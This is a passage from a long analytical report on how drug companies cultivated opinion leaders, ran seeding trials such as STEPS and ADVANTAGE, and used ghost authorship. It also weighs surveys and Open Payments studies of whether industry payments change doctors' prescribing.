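SmithKline Beecham also looked for agreement among ordinary prescribers. In 2000 it set up a programme called CASPPER, in which sales representatives approached doctors who had had good experiences with the antidepressant paroxetine and put them in touch with a medical writer, who would help them publish those experiences as case studies. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* reports that the company budgeted for 50 articles that year. Even if every case was genuine, the published cases would make the drug look better than doctors' overall experience with it, because a doctor whose patients had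 done badly on paroxetine had no reason to expect the same help.

### What the chosen doctors received

Parke-Davis gave opinion leaders audiences for its drug Neurontin (gabapentin). It paid physicians to moderate "educational" teleconferences, which its own documents show were meant to increase new prescriptions. In some cases it helped to set the agenda and secretly listened in. One agenda listed "how Neurontin evolved into a first line therapy option in your practice" as a topic for the moderator. The company also encouraged its sales staff to find strong advocates of the drug and train them to speak locally. It invited its speakers, who included heads of department and directors of clinical programmes, to special meetings that combined lectures on the clinical use of gabapentin with updates on the company's promotional strategy. Speakers who heard those updates would almost certainly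 have known that the company's interest was not purely educational.

Doctors also attended paid "consultants" meetings, supposedly to advise the company. It invited doctors to one such meeting largely because they prescribed a lot of seizure drugs, and gave its sales representatives worksheets for tracking their prescribing before and after. This suggests that the company wanted to influence their prescribing, not get their advice. Other meetings were for thought leaders. The notes for one regional business director's speech to them included the line "we would like to develop a close business relationship with you".

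Much of this money went to medical education firms as unrestricted grants, which in theory left the firms free to choose the content. But the same firms ran the company's advisory boards and helped plan its promotion. Worst Pills, Best Pills, a consumer publication, reports that the FDA let doctors learn about off-label uses at independent seminars, provided the company did not choose the speakers or shape the talks. It says the court papers revealed that Parke-Davis controlled nearly every aspect of these events.

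Some of the thought leaders received research money. A strategy document recommended keeping "key influencers" informed of openings in clinical trials and paying for small studies by "key customers". Five of the 40 asked for research funding or had it allocated to them, in sums of $32,000 to $75,000 each. From 1993 to 1997, lecture fees, research grants and educational grants together ranged from $10,250 to $158,250 per thought leader. These amounts were requested or allocated, so the company may not have paid all of them.

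The US Justice Department's figures were higher. Citing the department's sentencing memorandum, OpEdNews (2006), an opinion site, reports that Parke-Davis paid at least 20 doctors more than $50,000 for speaking, and some more than $250,000. The two sets of figures may cover different years.

A research grant can help an academic's career more than a lecture fee of the same size, since it can lead to publications, conference talks and the next grant. Some critics allege that a company can manufacture experts this way. The gabapentin documents support only part of that allegation. The thought leaders were already at major medical centres when Parke-Davis listed them, and nobody has compared their later careers with those of similar doctors who received nothing. The allegation fits the local speakers better, since the sales staff found them, trained them and gave them a platform.

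These activities were a large part of the marketing. The advertising and promotion budget for gabapentin was $40 million in 1998, and "professional education" accounted for between half and two-thirds of the budget from 1996 to 1998.

### Trials that recruited doctors as customers

In a seeding trial, a company recruits many doctors to study a drug, each with a few patients, mainly to get the doctors used to prescribing it. In one called STEPS, Parke-Davis asked doctors to add gabapentin to the treatment of patients whose seizures other drugs had not fully controlled. The doctors were to keep raising the dose until the seizures stopped or the patient reached 3,600 milligrams a day, twice the maximum the FDA had approved. The trial had no control group, and everyone knew what the patients were taking. According to *When Drug Marketing Masqueraded as Scientific Study* in Psychiatric News, Parke-Davis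 recruited 772 doctors and 2,759 patients, fewer than four patients per doctor. It paid $300 for each patient enrolled, which would come to about $830,000.

The published report said the study's purpose was to examine how well gabapentin worked at these doses. Company documents said it was to "teach physicians to titrate Neurontin to clinical effect", which means to keep raising the dose, and counted a larger market share and higher doses as signs of success. At least six of the report's nine authors had substantial financial ties to Parke-Davis. Between them they had taken part in 263 company-sponsored activities from 1993 to 1997.

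Samuel Krumholz, David Egilman and Joseph Ross, who had earlier led the study of Merck's ghostwriting, reconstructed the trial in 2011 from a fuller set of documents. The Hospitalist's *Subverting the Scientific Process* summarises their findings. Parke-Davis deliberately recruited doctors with little or no research experience and trained them poorly. Its sales representatives collected data on individual patients and sat in on appointments, where they promoted gabapentin and obstructed the use of rival drugs. One hospital's ethics board twice refused to approve the trial because its criteria were "too vague to allow any scientific conclusions".

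The marketing department tracked what the participating doctors prescribed without telling them. After the introductory briefing, their gabapentin prescriptions rose by 38% and their average dose by 10%. The company found no such rise among a comparison group of neurologists outside the trial. The doctors who agreed to take part may already have been more open to the drug, so the comparison cannot show how much of the rise the trial caused, and the marketing staff had an incentive to report success. But in June 1996, before any results from the trial had been published, a memo reported that the investigators were using the drug more, so the trial's findings cannot have convinced them.

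Merck's ADVANTAGE trial, a more contested case, began in 1999 as Vioxx was reaching the market. It compared Vioxx with an older painkiller, naproxen, for side effects such as heartburn and abdominal pain. According to the Los Angeles Times (2008), the trial involved 5,557 patients and 600 primary-care doctors, whom Merck's marketing and sales force had nominated. In *The ADVANTAGE seeding trial*, Hill, Ross and colleagues (2008) concluded from Merck's files that the marketing division had designed the trial, handled its data, and hidden its purpose from the patients, doctors and ethics boards. According to NEJM Clinician, after Vioxx was approved, Merck closely tracked how often the participating doctors prescribed it and a competing drug.

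One objective of the ADVANTAGE trial was to "provide product trial among a key physician group to accelerate uptake of Vioxx", according to a form nominating marketing employees for an internal award. In a separate memo, an employee conceded that ADVANTAGE might be a seeding study but asked colleagues not to use that term in internal writing.

Merck disputed nearly every point. *Bad seed?* (2008) reports the replies of Jonathan Edelman, a director at Merck's research laboratories. He said that the medical and scientific affairs department had designed the trial, and that the award form merely praised marketing staff for making use of the trial. He said the employee who wrote "seeding study" worked in public affairs and did not understand the term. He also said that ADVANTAGE tested how well patients in ordinary practices tolerated the drug, whereas Merck's larger trial, VIGOR, had looked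 at ulcers and bleeding. He added that the *Annals of Internal Medicine* had thought the results worth publishing.

Edelman's strongest point is about the science behind the trial, which Hill also called sound, though Hill thought VIGOR was better designed and that Merck already had its answer on tolerability. Hill's team searched about a million documents for terms such as "seeding trial" and "marketing", read about 2,000 of them and kept about 100. This method also favoured the critics, because it is good at finding marketing memos but would miss many of the memos in which scientists discussed the research question.

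Edelman is less convincing about Edward Scolnick, the head of Merck's research laboratories, who had called such trials "small marketing studies which are intellectually redundant". Edelman answered that Scolnick had been worried about the trial's heart data. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Merck faces another round of criticism* (2008) supports this, reporting that Scolnick feared the study might produce data that would cause trouble with the FDA. That explains why Scolnick was angry, but not why he called it a marketing study.

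The two sides also defined "seeding trial" differently. Edelman defined it as a trial with a strictly commercial purpose and no scientific benefit, a definition few trials would meet. If a seeding trial is instead one run mainly to get doctors to start using a drug, it can still produce sound data. Merck had good reason to want primary-care doctors for its research question, but it did not need its sales force to choose them, or to count their prescriptions afterwards. The evidence favours Hill on the main point, though one trial can serve two purposes and the documents don't show exactly how much each one mattered.

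Ross and Egilman worked on both reconstructions and had consulted for plaintiffs suing both companies, so the two studies are less independent of each other than they look. Harold Sox, the editor of the *Annals*, did not think the consulting was likely to have biased the study of the ADVANTAGE trial. He said that Merck had not told the journal of any marketing purpose when the journal published the trial's results in 2003. He and a fellow editor said of a doctor in such a trial, "Unwittingly, the physician joins the sponsor's marketing team."

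### Access to company data

Seeding trials gave doctors early experience of a drug but little information that others lacked. Companies also have unpublished trial results, and an academic who sees them first can write papers and give talks that others cannot. The evidence that companies built up opinion leaders this way is much more limited than the evidence about money. The clearest example comes from Johnson & Johnson, which makes the antipsychotic risperidone (Risperdal).

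In 2002 the company began to fund the Johnson & Johnson Center for Pediatric Psychopathology at Massachusetts General Hospital, led by Joseph Biederman, a Harvard child psychiatrist. The centre's *Annual Report 2002* (2002), which a lawsuit later made public, lists three criteria for its research: that it improve the care of children, meet high scientific standards and "move forward the commercial goals of J&J". The data sets available to the centre through the company included a double-blind trial of Risperdal in children with conduct disorder and intellectual disability. Janssen, a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary, had already reported that the drug helped with conduct disorder, and the centre planned to reanalyse the data to see whether it also helped with mania and anxiety.

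Reanalysing a finished trial is ordinary and useful research, but the centre seemed to know a lot about the results in advance. It planned to use data from Janssen's studies to validate a subtype of mood disorder, which would "alert physicians to the existence of a large group of children" who might benefit from Risperdal. The FDA did not approve Risperdal for children with bipolar disorder until 2007, according to *Papers reveal push on drug firm funds*, after the centre had closed.

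The centre also offered other ways to build a reputation. It supported junior faculty who wanted to become experts in the field, planned courses to teach paediatricians to diagnose and treat bipolar disorder, and held a yearly international conference on the condition. Janssen and the US National Institute of Mental Health both paid for the conference.

In an email from the same year, Gahan Pandina, a Johnson & Johnson executive, sent Biederman a short abstract of a Risperdal study for a psychiatric conference and asked him to sign a form naming himself as its author. Pandina told him that the children on placebo had also improved significantly, but the draft abstract stated that only the children on Risperdal had improved. CorpWatch's *Research Center Tied to Drug Company*, a reposted newspaper report, quotes Biederman's reply that he would review the abstract that morning and be happy to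 sign. The documents do not show whether he approved a final version that still said only the Risperdal group had improved.

Biederman had standing of his own, and he and the company could each put pressure on the other. In 1999 a marketing executive, John Bruins, described him to his superiors as a proud national figure with "a very short fuse". Biederman had been furious when the company refused him a $280,000 research grant, and Bruins claimed that its business in his area of control had since disappeared. Bruins was trying to get a $3,000 lecture fee approved, so he may have exaggerated. Another executive wrote in 2002 that Biederman had approached the company several times to propose the centre. The company gave it $700,000 that year.

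These examples show that privileged data could come with a company's support, but not that companies used it as a reward, or how often they did. A company may also give an academic only the data it has selected. In the gabapentin files, two nearly identical trials of the drug as a sole treatment for seizures gave conflicting results, and the company's core marketing team decided that the negative one would "not be published". Steinman's team found only the positive trial in the literature. A speaker who had read everything in print would still have given audiences a misleading account.

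### Information going back to the company

Doctors whom a company had cultivated also had information the company wanted. One of the best-known cases is that of Steven Haffner, a diabetes researcher at the University of Texas and a consultant to GSK, which sold the diabetes drug rosiglitazone as Avandia. In 2007 the *New England Journal of Medicine* asked him to review a manuscript by Steven Nissen and Kathy Wolski. They had pooled the results of earlier trials and found that rosiglitazone increased the risk of heart attack by 43%, although the absolute difference in heart attacks was small.

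Peer reviewers promise to keep a manuscript confidential, but on 3 May, more than two weeks before publication, Haffner sent his copy to GSK, where it circulated widely. *Rosiglitazone, marketing, and medical science* (2010) reports that by 4 May a GSK statistician who had been looking for flaws in the analysis wrote that there was "no statistical reason for disregarding the findings as presented", and that on 8 May the company's head of research noted that the FDA, Nissen and GSK had all reached comparable conclusions. According to the US Senate Finance Committee, as reported in the PLOS blog post *The numbers are the numbers*, the leak gave GSK a chance to try to limit the effect of the paper.

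"Why I sent it is a mystery," Haffner told the journal *Nature*, as quoted in *More twists to Avandia saga* (McDonald, 2008). Nothing in these accounts suggests that GSK asked him for the manuscript. But companies did hope for such warnings. When the Janssen employee listed in 2002 what friendly doctors could do for the opioid Duragesic, she included telling the company about forthcoming publications. Her email comes from the opioid industry's files and dates from the same year and corporate group as the Biederman documents. A consulting relationship can lead a consultant to leak a manuscript without being asked, if he has come to feel that he is helping colleagues.

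### Whose opinions the doctors were giving

Academics who worked with drug companies often said that they had given their real opinions. Biederman said that his interests were "solely in the advancement of medical treatment", although a congressional investigation found that he had not reported to Harvard at least $1.4 million of income from Johnson & Johnson and other makers of antipsychotics. Massachusetts General Hospital responded that its grant agreements had limited the centre to scientific and educational purposes. In a tribute on the hospital's website, his colleagues remembered him as a fierce advocate for patients and the most cited psychiatrist in the world by 2007.

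Companies also need experts for reasons other than marketing. Pfizer's spokesman said that physicians advised the company on trial design, which is necessary work. The Johnson & Johnson centre also had a fair argument. Nearly all psychiatric drugs that children took at the time were prescribed off-label, with little evidence about safety, and a company that made one was an obvious source of money and data for the missing studies.

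Steinman told HealthDay that most of these doctors did what they believed was right, and that the drug industry "is not evil". He objected that doctors could not recognise much of the activity as promotion. Mark Fendrick, whose name also appeared on the publishing company's list in the Merck files, told the same reporter that it was ultimately up to practitioners to weigh the risks and benefits of a treatment, and that they could say no. But a doctor who took a lecture for independent teaching would have had no reason to discount it. If a company mostly funds people who already agree with it, the audience will hear a lopsided selection of opinion even if every speaker is sincere.

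It is harder to establish how far the practices extended beyond these companies. *UCSF VA researchers call drug company deceptions typical* (Tokar, 2009) reports that Steinman and a co-author, Seth Landefeld, called the gabapentin campaign typical of the industry. However, *What did the scientific literature learn from internal company documents*, a review of studies based on such documents, found that those studies covered only a handful of products. Sergio Sismondo, a philosopher of science, instead did fieldwork among the people who manage opinion leaders for companies. He calls the whole process "ghost management", of which ghostwriting is only one part. His subjects were not defending themselves in court, but they sell a service and have their own reasons to make it sound effective.

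Not every academic went along with the company either. GSK's own trial, RECORD, was under way when Nissen's analysis appeared, and the academics on the trial's steering committee saw its results before publication. *Setting the RECORD straight* (2010) quotes an email in which one of them told GSK's staff that the trial's heart attack figures were "not inconsistent with Nissen's", and that the manuscript seemed to play down a 239% increase in heart failure. The manuscript still went to the journal with a claim that RECORD contradicted Nissen. After reading the reviews, the journal's editors told the authors to remove or modify that claim.

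## Surveys and counts of hidden authorship and company control of data

Court files can't show how common hidden authorship was, so researchers have tried to estimate it by questioning authors, by comparing the plans for clinical trials with the published reports, and by tracing the articles on one communications company's list. Their estimates range from a few per cent of articles to more than nine in ten, largely because they defined ghost authors differently.

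### What authors said about their own articles

For *Prevalence of articles with honorary authors and ghost authors* (1998), Annette Flanagin, an editor at *JAMA*, and her colleagues surveyed authors whose articles had appeared in six medical journals in 1996. Three of the journals were large general ones, including *JAMA*. The others were smaller journals that also published supplements, among them the *American Journal of Obstetrics and Gynecology*, which later published Eden's review for Wyeth. The team wrote to each article's corresponding author, the person who deals with the journal, and 809 of 1,179 (69%) replied.

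An abstract in Peer Review Congress' *1997 Abstracts* (1997) describes a questionnaire that asked what each named author had done and what unidentified authors and writers had contributed. By the respondents' accounts, 11% of the articles had a ghost author, someone who had contributed substantially but wasn't listed as an author. Guest authors, whom the researchers call honorary authors, appeared on 19%, and a few articles had both.

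Wislar, Flanagin and colleagues (2011), in *Honorary and ghost authorship in high impact biomedical journals*, asked 896 authors similar questions about articles from 2008, and 630 replied. Ghost authorship had fallen significantly, from 11.5% to 7.9%, in statistical terms. Guest authorship had changed little, from 19.3% to 17.6%.

The fall in ghost authorship may not reflect a change in authors' behavior, because the two surveys covered different journals. Wislar's team dropped the three smaller journals and added *The Lancet*, *Nature Medicine* and *PLoS Medicine*. In 1996 the rate had ranged from 7% to 16% depending on the journal, so the change of journals alone could have produced a fall of this size.

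The journals that Wislar's team dropped were also the most likely to publish the kind of article that Wyeth paid for. In the 1996 sample, ghost-authored articles in the smaller journals were much more likely to be reviews than those in the large ones. In 2008, across six leading journals, authors reported ghosts on 11.9% of research reports and 6.0% of reviews. Company files show that marketing staff concentrated on reviews, so many of the ghosts reported in 2008 were probably people such as junior researchers or statisticians whom a large team had left off the author list.

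Some ghost authorship has nothing to do with drug companies. *And the credit goes to …*, a survey of social scientists, found that about 3% of 1,878 papers had at least one ghost author under the ICMJE's rules. This is a reason not to attribute the whole 11% to industry, though it is an imperfect baseline because medical teams are often larger and the survey questions differed.

### Who did not reply, and who did not know

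Nearly a third of authors in each survey did not answer. The true rate of ghost authorship in 1996 would have been about 8% if none of the missing articles had a ghost author, and about 39% if all of them did. For 2008, the range is 5% to 36%. Neither extreme is plausible, but the two ranges overlap almost entirely. Non-response makes the level of ghost authorship more uncertain than the trend, because the two surveys had nearly the same reply rate.

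Those who did reply may not have been candid. Between the two surveys, ghostwriting became a scandal, and *JAMA* published the study of Merck's files. Two of Wislar's co-authors, Catherine DeAngelis and Phil Fontanarosa, wrote the accompanying editorial. An author who had signed a company's draft therefore had more reason to deny it in the second survey. Flanagin's team had promised to preserve anonymity, but that would have encouraged candor only if respondents believed the promise.

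Other authors may have answered honestly and still been wrong. Sergio Sismondo, the philosopher who studied the managers of opinion leaders, points out in *Ghost Management* that guest authors may not see enough of an article's production to know that a company managed it. He adds that surveys of ghostwriting do not measure such management anyway. Bero, a co-author of Steinman's gabapentin study, told Inside Higher Ed in 2009 that journals miss ghostwriting unless they ask a really explicit question about it. Authors who do not know about a company's role could not report it even if asked explicitly.

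Medical writers, who know more about their own part, report a much higher figure. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Ghost guardians* (2011) cited a survey of members of the American and European medical writers' associations as putting the incidence of ghostwriting at 42% in 2008, down from 62% in 2005. A reader corrected the post, explaining that the 42% was the share of the writers' own contributions that went unacknowledged. Nobody knows what share of all articles professional writers work on. If it were a tenth, to take an illustrative number, about 4% of all articles would have had an unacknowledged professional writer. That is lower than Wislar's figure for ghost authors of every kind, so both surveys could be right.

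### Comparing trial plans with published reports

Researchers who have documents from before publication can avoid relying on authors' memory and candour. Gøtzsche, Hróbjartsson and colleagues (2007), in *Ghost Authorship in Industry-Initiated Randomised Trials*, obtained the protocols (the written plans) of 274 trials that ethics committees in Copenhagen and Frederiksberg had approved in 1994 and 1995. Only 102 of the trials had been completed and published, and companies had initiated 44 of these. Two observers separately extracted data on who had done what, and neither handled both the protocol and the published report of the same trial.

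They counted a report as having a ghost author if someone who had written the protocol, analysed the data or written the manuscript was not named in its author list, study group, writing committee or acknowledgements. By that test, 33 of the 44 reports (75%) had a ghost author. The sample was small, so the confidence interval is wide, from 60% to 87%.

In 31 of the 33 trials with ghost authors, the ghosts were statisticians. Often the team had to infer that one was missing. Twenty-six protocols stated that the company would analyse the data or write the report, yet only three of the 44 published reports had a statistician among the authors. Gøtzsche and colleagues concede that a named company employee who was not a statistician might have done the analysis, but they think this unlikely because large drug companies usually have strong statistics departments.

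Their other evidence is more direct but covers few trials. Five protocols named the person who wrote them, in every case a company employee. None of these employees appeared in the published reports, although one protocol included a promise to list its author.

Elizabeth Wager, who has helped to write codes of publishing practice for drug companies, thought the protocols were a poor guide to who had written the articles. In *Authors, Ghosts, Damned Lies, and Statisticians* (2007), she explains that the people who write protocols tend to work inside the company, while those who write articles are more often freelancers or agency staff. The protocols did not mention medical writers at all. The 75% figure therefore mostly reflects unnamed statisticians and is weak evidence of how often people like DesignWrite's staff wrote the text.

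### How the definition moves the figure

The same 44 reports yield very different rates depending on who counts as a ghost.

| Who counts as a ghost author | Reports | Share of 44 |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone who did an author's work but is not listed as an author, even if the report thanks them | 40 | 91% |
| Only people whom the report neither lists nor thanks | 33 | 75% |
| The same, leaving out statisticians | 2, perhaps a few more | 5%, perhaps somewhat more |

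The last row is calculated by subtraction from the published totals. It is uncertain because a report that left out its statistician may also have left out the person who wrote the protocol.

The first two rows differ by seven reports, whose acknowledgements thanked someone for the statistics, the protocol or the writing. Readers of those reports could at least see that someone else had been involved, which is all that many journals ask for medical writers. Counting the acknowledged contributors as ghost authors makes sense only if the complaint is that contributors lose credit, which matters a good deal to statisticians but doesn't mislead doctors.

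It is harder to decide whether to drop the statisticians. Gøtzsche and colleagues argue that the statistical report has a crucial influence on what the article says, so leaving out a company statistician hides the company's part in the research. They also think it unfair to deny the person who did the analysis a chance to comment on the paper and approve it. They are right about the influence, but 28 of the 44 reports listed a company employee as an author. Most readers could therefore see that the company had taken part, though not that it had done the analysis. Leaving out a statistician still matters, but less than leaving out a marketing department's writer.

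The figure has nonetheless spread as a measure of ghostwriting. Yadav and Rawal (2018), in *Ghostwriters in the scientific world*, put the extent of ghostwriting "between 0.9%-75%", where the low end comes from surveys of authors and the high end from missing statisticians. They also cite David Healy for the claim that most articles on pharmaceuticals were ghostwritten. Their source is a letter whose title includes the complaint that a figure for ghostwritten articles "was misquoted".

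Measured rates of guest authorship vary in the same way. For *Authorship decision-making in the field of orthopedic surgery and sports medicine*, researchers asked surgeons both what their co-authors on a paper had done and whether any of them was an honorary author. Under the guidelines, 41.9% had a co-author whose tasks did not justify authorship, but only 14.7% thought they had an honorary one.

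Journals' own forms have a similar effect. *Authorship Criteria and Disclosure of Contributions* compared three journals that used different forms for declaring contributions. Based on the published contribution statements, 60% of articles in *Annals of Internal Medicine* had an honorary author, against 21% in the *BMJ* and 4% in *JAMA*. The wording of the forms probably accounts for much of the gap, since researchers who submitted to *JAMA* are unlikely to have been fifteen times more scrupulous.

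### One agency's articles on sertraline

Healy, the psychiatrist who had refused to sign a company's review, took a different approach with Cattell in 2003, working from a list that had come out in a lawsuit. Current Medical Directions, a medical communications company in New York, had drawn up the list for Pfizer in January 1999. It gave the status of 85 articles on sertraline, the Pfizer antidepressant sold as Zoloft. Levin reports in *What's in a name?* that four of the articles did not yet have an author.

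Healy and Cattell found that 55 of the 85 had appeared in print by early 2001. For comparison, they searched two databases for other 1998 articles with sertraline in the title and kept the 41 about treating patients.

| | Articles on the agency's list | Other articles |
|---|---|---|
| Number of articles | 55 | 41 |
| Average length in pages | 10.7 | 3.4 |
| Average number of authors | 6.6 | 3.0 |
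| Average publications in Medline per academic author | 70 | 37 |
| Average citations (1998 articles only) | 20.2 | 3.7, or 7.7 without letters |

The articles on the list also appeared in better journals. Six were in the *American Journal of Psychiatry*, three in *JAMA* and three in *Archives of General Psychiatry*. Only one of the other articles appeared in any of these, and most were in lower-ranked journals. Every clinical trial on the list favoured sertraline. Of the 41 other articles, 18 were favourable, 20 were unfavourable and three were ambiguous. Most of the unfavourable ones described side effects.

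A doctor who read the leading journals would thus have seen mostly the company's evidence. It is much less clear how much the agency contributed to this. The list included reports of 25 clinical trials, while 16 of the other articles were letters and only six were randomized trials. Researchers cite large trials more than case reports regardless of who wrote them, and leading journals prefer to publish large trials. Excluding the letters cut the citation gap from more than fivefold to under threefold, and comparing trials only with trials might have cut it further. Having eminent authors may also have helped, but Healy and Cattell's figures can't separate that effect from those of study size and type.

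Some later accounts also mistake the 55 articles for a count of ghostwriting. Langdon-Neuner describes all 55 as the work of the agency's writers, but Healy and Cattell noted that the list marked 23 of the 85 as possibly originating in a communications agency, and that 13 of the 55 showed no sign of either a company author or an agency. They grouped the articles by whether the authors could share the raw data with other scientists, which they judged from the type of article without asking the authors. *A portrait of commissioned literature* (Bernisson, 2026) reports that Sismondo later estimated from such a list that communications companies had managed between 18% and 40% of articles on Zoloft. That is probably the best available figure for a company's share of the literature on a drug, but it covers only one drug, at the height of its marketing.

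### Who held the data

Healy and Cattell also checked some of the articles against Pfizer's own figures. In one trial, a patient on sertraline died by suicide and three others stopped treatment because of growing suicidal thoughts. The published article mentioned none of this. Six articles on the list concerned children and adolescents. The patients they covered made six suicidal acts while taking sertraline, but the articles mentioned only one. Four of the six acts occurred in a group of 44 depressed patients, a rate of 9%. The article on sertraline for depressed children reported only side effects that occurred in more than 10% of patients.

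A 10% cut-off is an ordinary way to shorten a table, and there is no evidence that anyone chose it to hide the suicidal acts. But, as with Study 329, an academic who received only a summary could not have noticed what it left out. Healy and Cattell could not establish what the named authors had seen. They considered turning the raw records into tables a central part of authorship, and companies or their contractors nearly always did that work.

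The Danish protocols suggest that academics usually joined after that step. None of the 44 stated that the doctors running the trial would take part in analysing the data. In three trials doctors sat on committees that checked outcomes or cleaned the data, and in three more they decided together with the company which data to exclude. Some doctors may have seen more, since the protocols don't cover what happened informally. Gøtzsche and colleagues also cite an earlier analysis in which the odds of recommending the new drug were 5.3 times as high in trials with commercial funding, even after allowing for how well the drug had worked. Control over the wording of those papers therefore seems to have mattered, as well as control over the numbers.

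Contracts also gave companies a say over publication. The largest count, *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights*, examined 647 protocols for trials with industry involvement that six ethics committees approved between 2000 and 2003. Of these, 456 mentioned an agreement about publishing the results, and 393 of the 456 (86%) gave the company a right to review or disapprove the manuscript. Another 39 set no constraints, and 24 referred to separate documents that the researchers could not see.

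The 86% combines the right to read a manuscript a month before submission, which lets a company look for errors or protect a patent application, with the right to disapprove it, which lets a company stop unwelcome results from being published. The figure doesn't show how often companies used either right. It is also a percentage of only the protocols that mentioned an agreement, and the 393 are 61% of all 647 protocols.

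The researchers also read the agreements for 268 trials that were later published. In 197 of these (74%), the journal article did not mention the agreement, so readers could not tell whether the authors had been free to publish or the company had a veto. The ICMJE's 2026 request about access to data addresses a different problem, since an author can have full access and still need the company's permission to publish.

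### Whether later counts show a change

Few later surveys are comparable to those of 1996 and 2008. Most cover guest authorship in a single specialty and have far lower response rates. Matawlie, Arjun Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Honorary authorship in high-impact journals in anaesthesia and pain medicine*, got replies from 22% of the authors they contacted. *Understanding of Authorship Guidelines and the Frequency of Authorship Misuse*, a survey of biomedical researchers in Qatar, had a 9% response rate. It counted people who had ever encountered ghost or honorary authorship, which is bound to give a higher figure than a rate per article.

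In *Honorary authorship is highly prevalent in health sciences*, Meursinge Reynders, ter Riet and colleagues (2024) pooled 19 surveys and estimated the prevalence of honorary, or guest, authorship at 26%, 18% or 51%, depending on how the question was worded. They rated all 19 surveys as low in quality. The results are good evidence that guest authorship remained common, but they can't reliably show whether it was rising or falling.

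Bernisson's study is the most recent attempt to map the literature that companies commission. She assembled 29,911 papers, 25,423 of which acknowledge medical writing. She found most of them by searching for that phrase, so they can't be used to estimate what share of papers hide medical writing. Better evidence comes from a smaller group of 4,784 papers that she found through the websites of communications and research companies or through publication lists in court archives. Only 18% of these acknowledged such a company, and 34% had one among the authors' affiliations, so at least about 48% named no such company in either place.

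That doesn't mean half of them were ghostwritten, because a paper can acknowledge a writer by name without naming her employer, and some of the firms on the list do research as well as writing. One of them, the Research Triangle Institute, accounts for more than two-thirds of the papers with a company affiliation. Firms also merge and change their names, so a search for company names will miss some. Bernisson thinks that papers now acknowledge communications companies more often, and the thousands of acknowledgements she collected at least show that disclosure has become routine for some sponsors. She also considers it difficult, if not impossible, to count the rest precisely.

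## Payment records and randomized trials on whether opinion leaders change prescribing

Drug companies' files show that they expected opinion leaders to sell drugs, but a marketing department's expectations are poor evidence that the payments increased sales. Researchers have looked for better evidence by comparing payment records with what doctors prescribed, and by running randomized trials of whether respected local doctors can change how their colleagues treat patients.

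### The Open Payments database

Since 2013 the Physician Payments Sunshine Act has required drug and medical device makers to report what they give to American doctors. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, publishes the reports in a searchable database called Open Payments.

In 2025, the latest year covered by CMS's *Data Overview*, 1,833 companies reported payments and ownership stakes worth $14.67 billion. These appeared in 17.07 million records, and 667,898 physicians had at least one. Most of the total, $9.50 billion, was for research, and $1.25 billion was the value of stakes that doctors or their families held in the companies. The remaining $3.92 billion was "general" payments, which include speaking fees, consulting fees and meals and are the closest category to the opinion-leader marketing in the court files. General payments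 rose about 18% from the $3.33 billion that CMS (2025) reported for 2024.

Most doctors receive little money from industry. According to CMS, 57% of physicians received something in 2024, and half received $172 or more in general payments. Between 2014 and 2016, payments of more than $1,000 made up only 3% of all payments but nearly 80% of the money.

The database has gaps. CMS's *Data Collection* explains that companies need not report very small payments unless a doctor's total for the year passes a threshold, and companies can delay publication of some research payments for up to four years. The records also begin in mid-2013, long after the campaigns for Prempro, Vioxx and Neurontin, so nobody can use them to test whether the marketing in those court files worked. The evidence on prescribing comes from other drugs in a later period.

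### Do paid doctors prescribe more?

Almost every study finds that opinion leaders change prescribing. In *Physician Payments from Industry Are Associated with Greater Medicare Part D Prescribing*, Perlis and Perlis (2016) linked the 2013 payments to Medicare's prescription records for 725,169 prescribers. Of these, 47.1% had been paid, and the median total they received was only $138. Across the 12 specialties examined, the more money doctors received, the more their prescriptions cost Medicare.

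*Are financial payments from the pharmaceutical industry associated with physician prescribing?* (Mitchell, Trivedi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 36 studies containing 101 analyses. According to HealthDay (2020), which covered the review when it first appeared online, 30 of the studies linked payments to increased prescribing in every analysis, and the other six had mixed results. I.M. Matters' *Pharma payments associated with increased prescribing, systematic review finds* (2020) adds that prescribing tended to rise after payments and to rise more when payments were larger, which the reviewers took as a sign that payments caused the increase.

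Such agreement across many drugs and specialties is very unlikely to be due to chance. It doesn't establish the cause, though, because all 36 studies could share the same flaw. The tally also records only the direction of each result, not its size. JournalFeed notes that 35 of the 36 studies were American.

### Whether companies pay doctors who already prescribe

The rival explanation is that companies choose to pay doctors who already prescribe heavily. Parke-Davis's files showed that it picked many doctors partly because they already prescribed a lot of seizure drugs. If companies generally do this, paid doctors will prescribe more than unpaid ones even if the payments change no one's mind. The American Medical Association stresses a related point, that payments do not necessarily imply undue influence, according to Healthcare Brew's *Pharma companies paid providers $14.7 billion in 2025.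 What does that mean?*

Hartung, Johnston and colleagues (2018), in *Industry Payments to Physician Specialists Who Prescribe Repository Corticotropin*, found that the manufacturer of this expensive hormone drug had paid 207 of the 235 specialists who prescribed it frequently to Medicare patients. More than a fifth had received over $10,000, and Medicare spent more on the prescriptions of those who had received more. The payments may have persuaded doctors to prescribe the drug, but a company selling a niche drug also has good reason to hire the few doctors who already use it as speakers. Either would produce these figures, which makes the two explanations hard to separate.

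A dose-response relationship is usually good evidence of cause, but it is weaker here because the company decides how much to spend on each doctor. A sales representative may visit a doctor more often, and buy more lunches, because that doctor has many suitable patients and already prescribes more.

Studies that follow doctors over time give better evidence. Zezza and Bachhuber (2018), in *Payments from drug companies to physicians are associated with higher volume*, compared changes in prescribing between doctors who received their first recorded opioid payment in 2014 or 2015 and unpaid doctors in the same state and specialty whose patients had earlier cost Medicare similar amounts in opioids. The paid doctors went on to prescribe more opioids, and more expensive ones. Because the two groups started at a similar level, the difference cannot be explained by companies paying doctors who already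 prescribed more. But companies could have chosen doctors whose prescribing was about to grow.

The estimates also depend on which other factors a study adjusts for. *Bias amplification in the g-computation algorithm for time-varying treatments* followed 250,944 physicians. Those who received opioid payments in both 2016 and 2017 had an opioid prescribing rate in 2018 about 16% higher than that of doctors who received none. Adjusting for payments the doctors had received for other drugs reduced the difference to 13.5%. For doctors paid only in 2017, it fell by half, from 7.4% to 3.6%. The paper examines a statistical method in which adjusting for the wrong variable can add bias, so the lower figures are not necessarily more accurate. Doctors paid in both years prescribed the most with or without this adjustment. But doctors paid only in 2016 prescribed more in 2018 than those paid only in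 2017, which is odd if payments work by persuading doctors and the effect fades over time.

### Colleagues who received nothing

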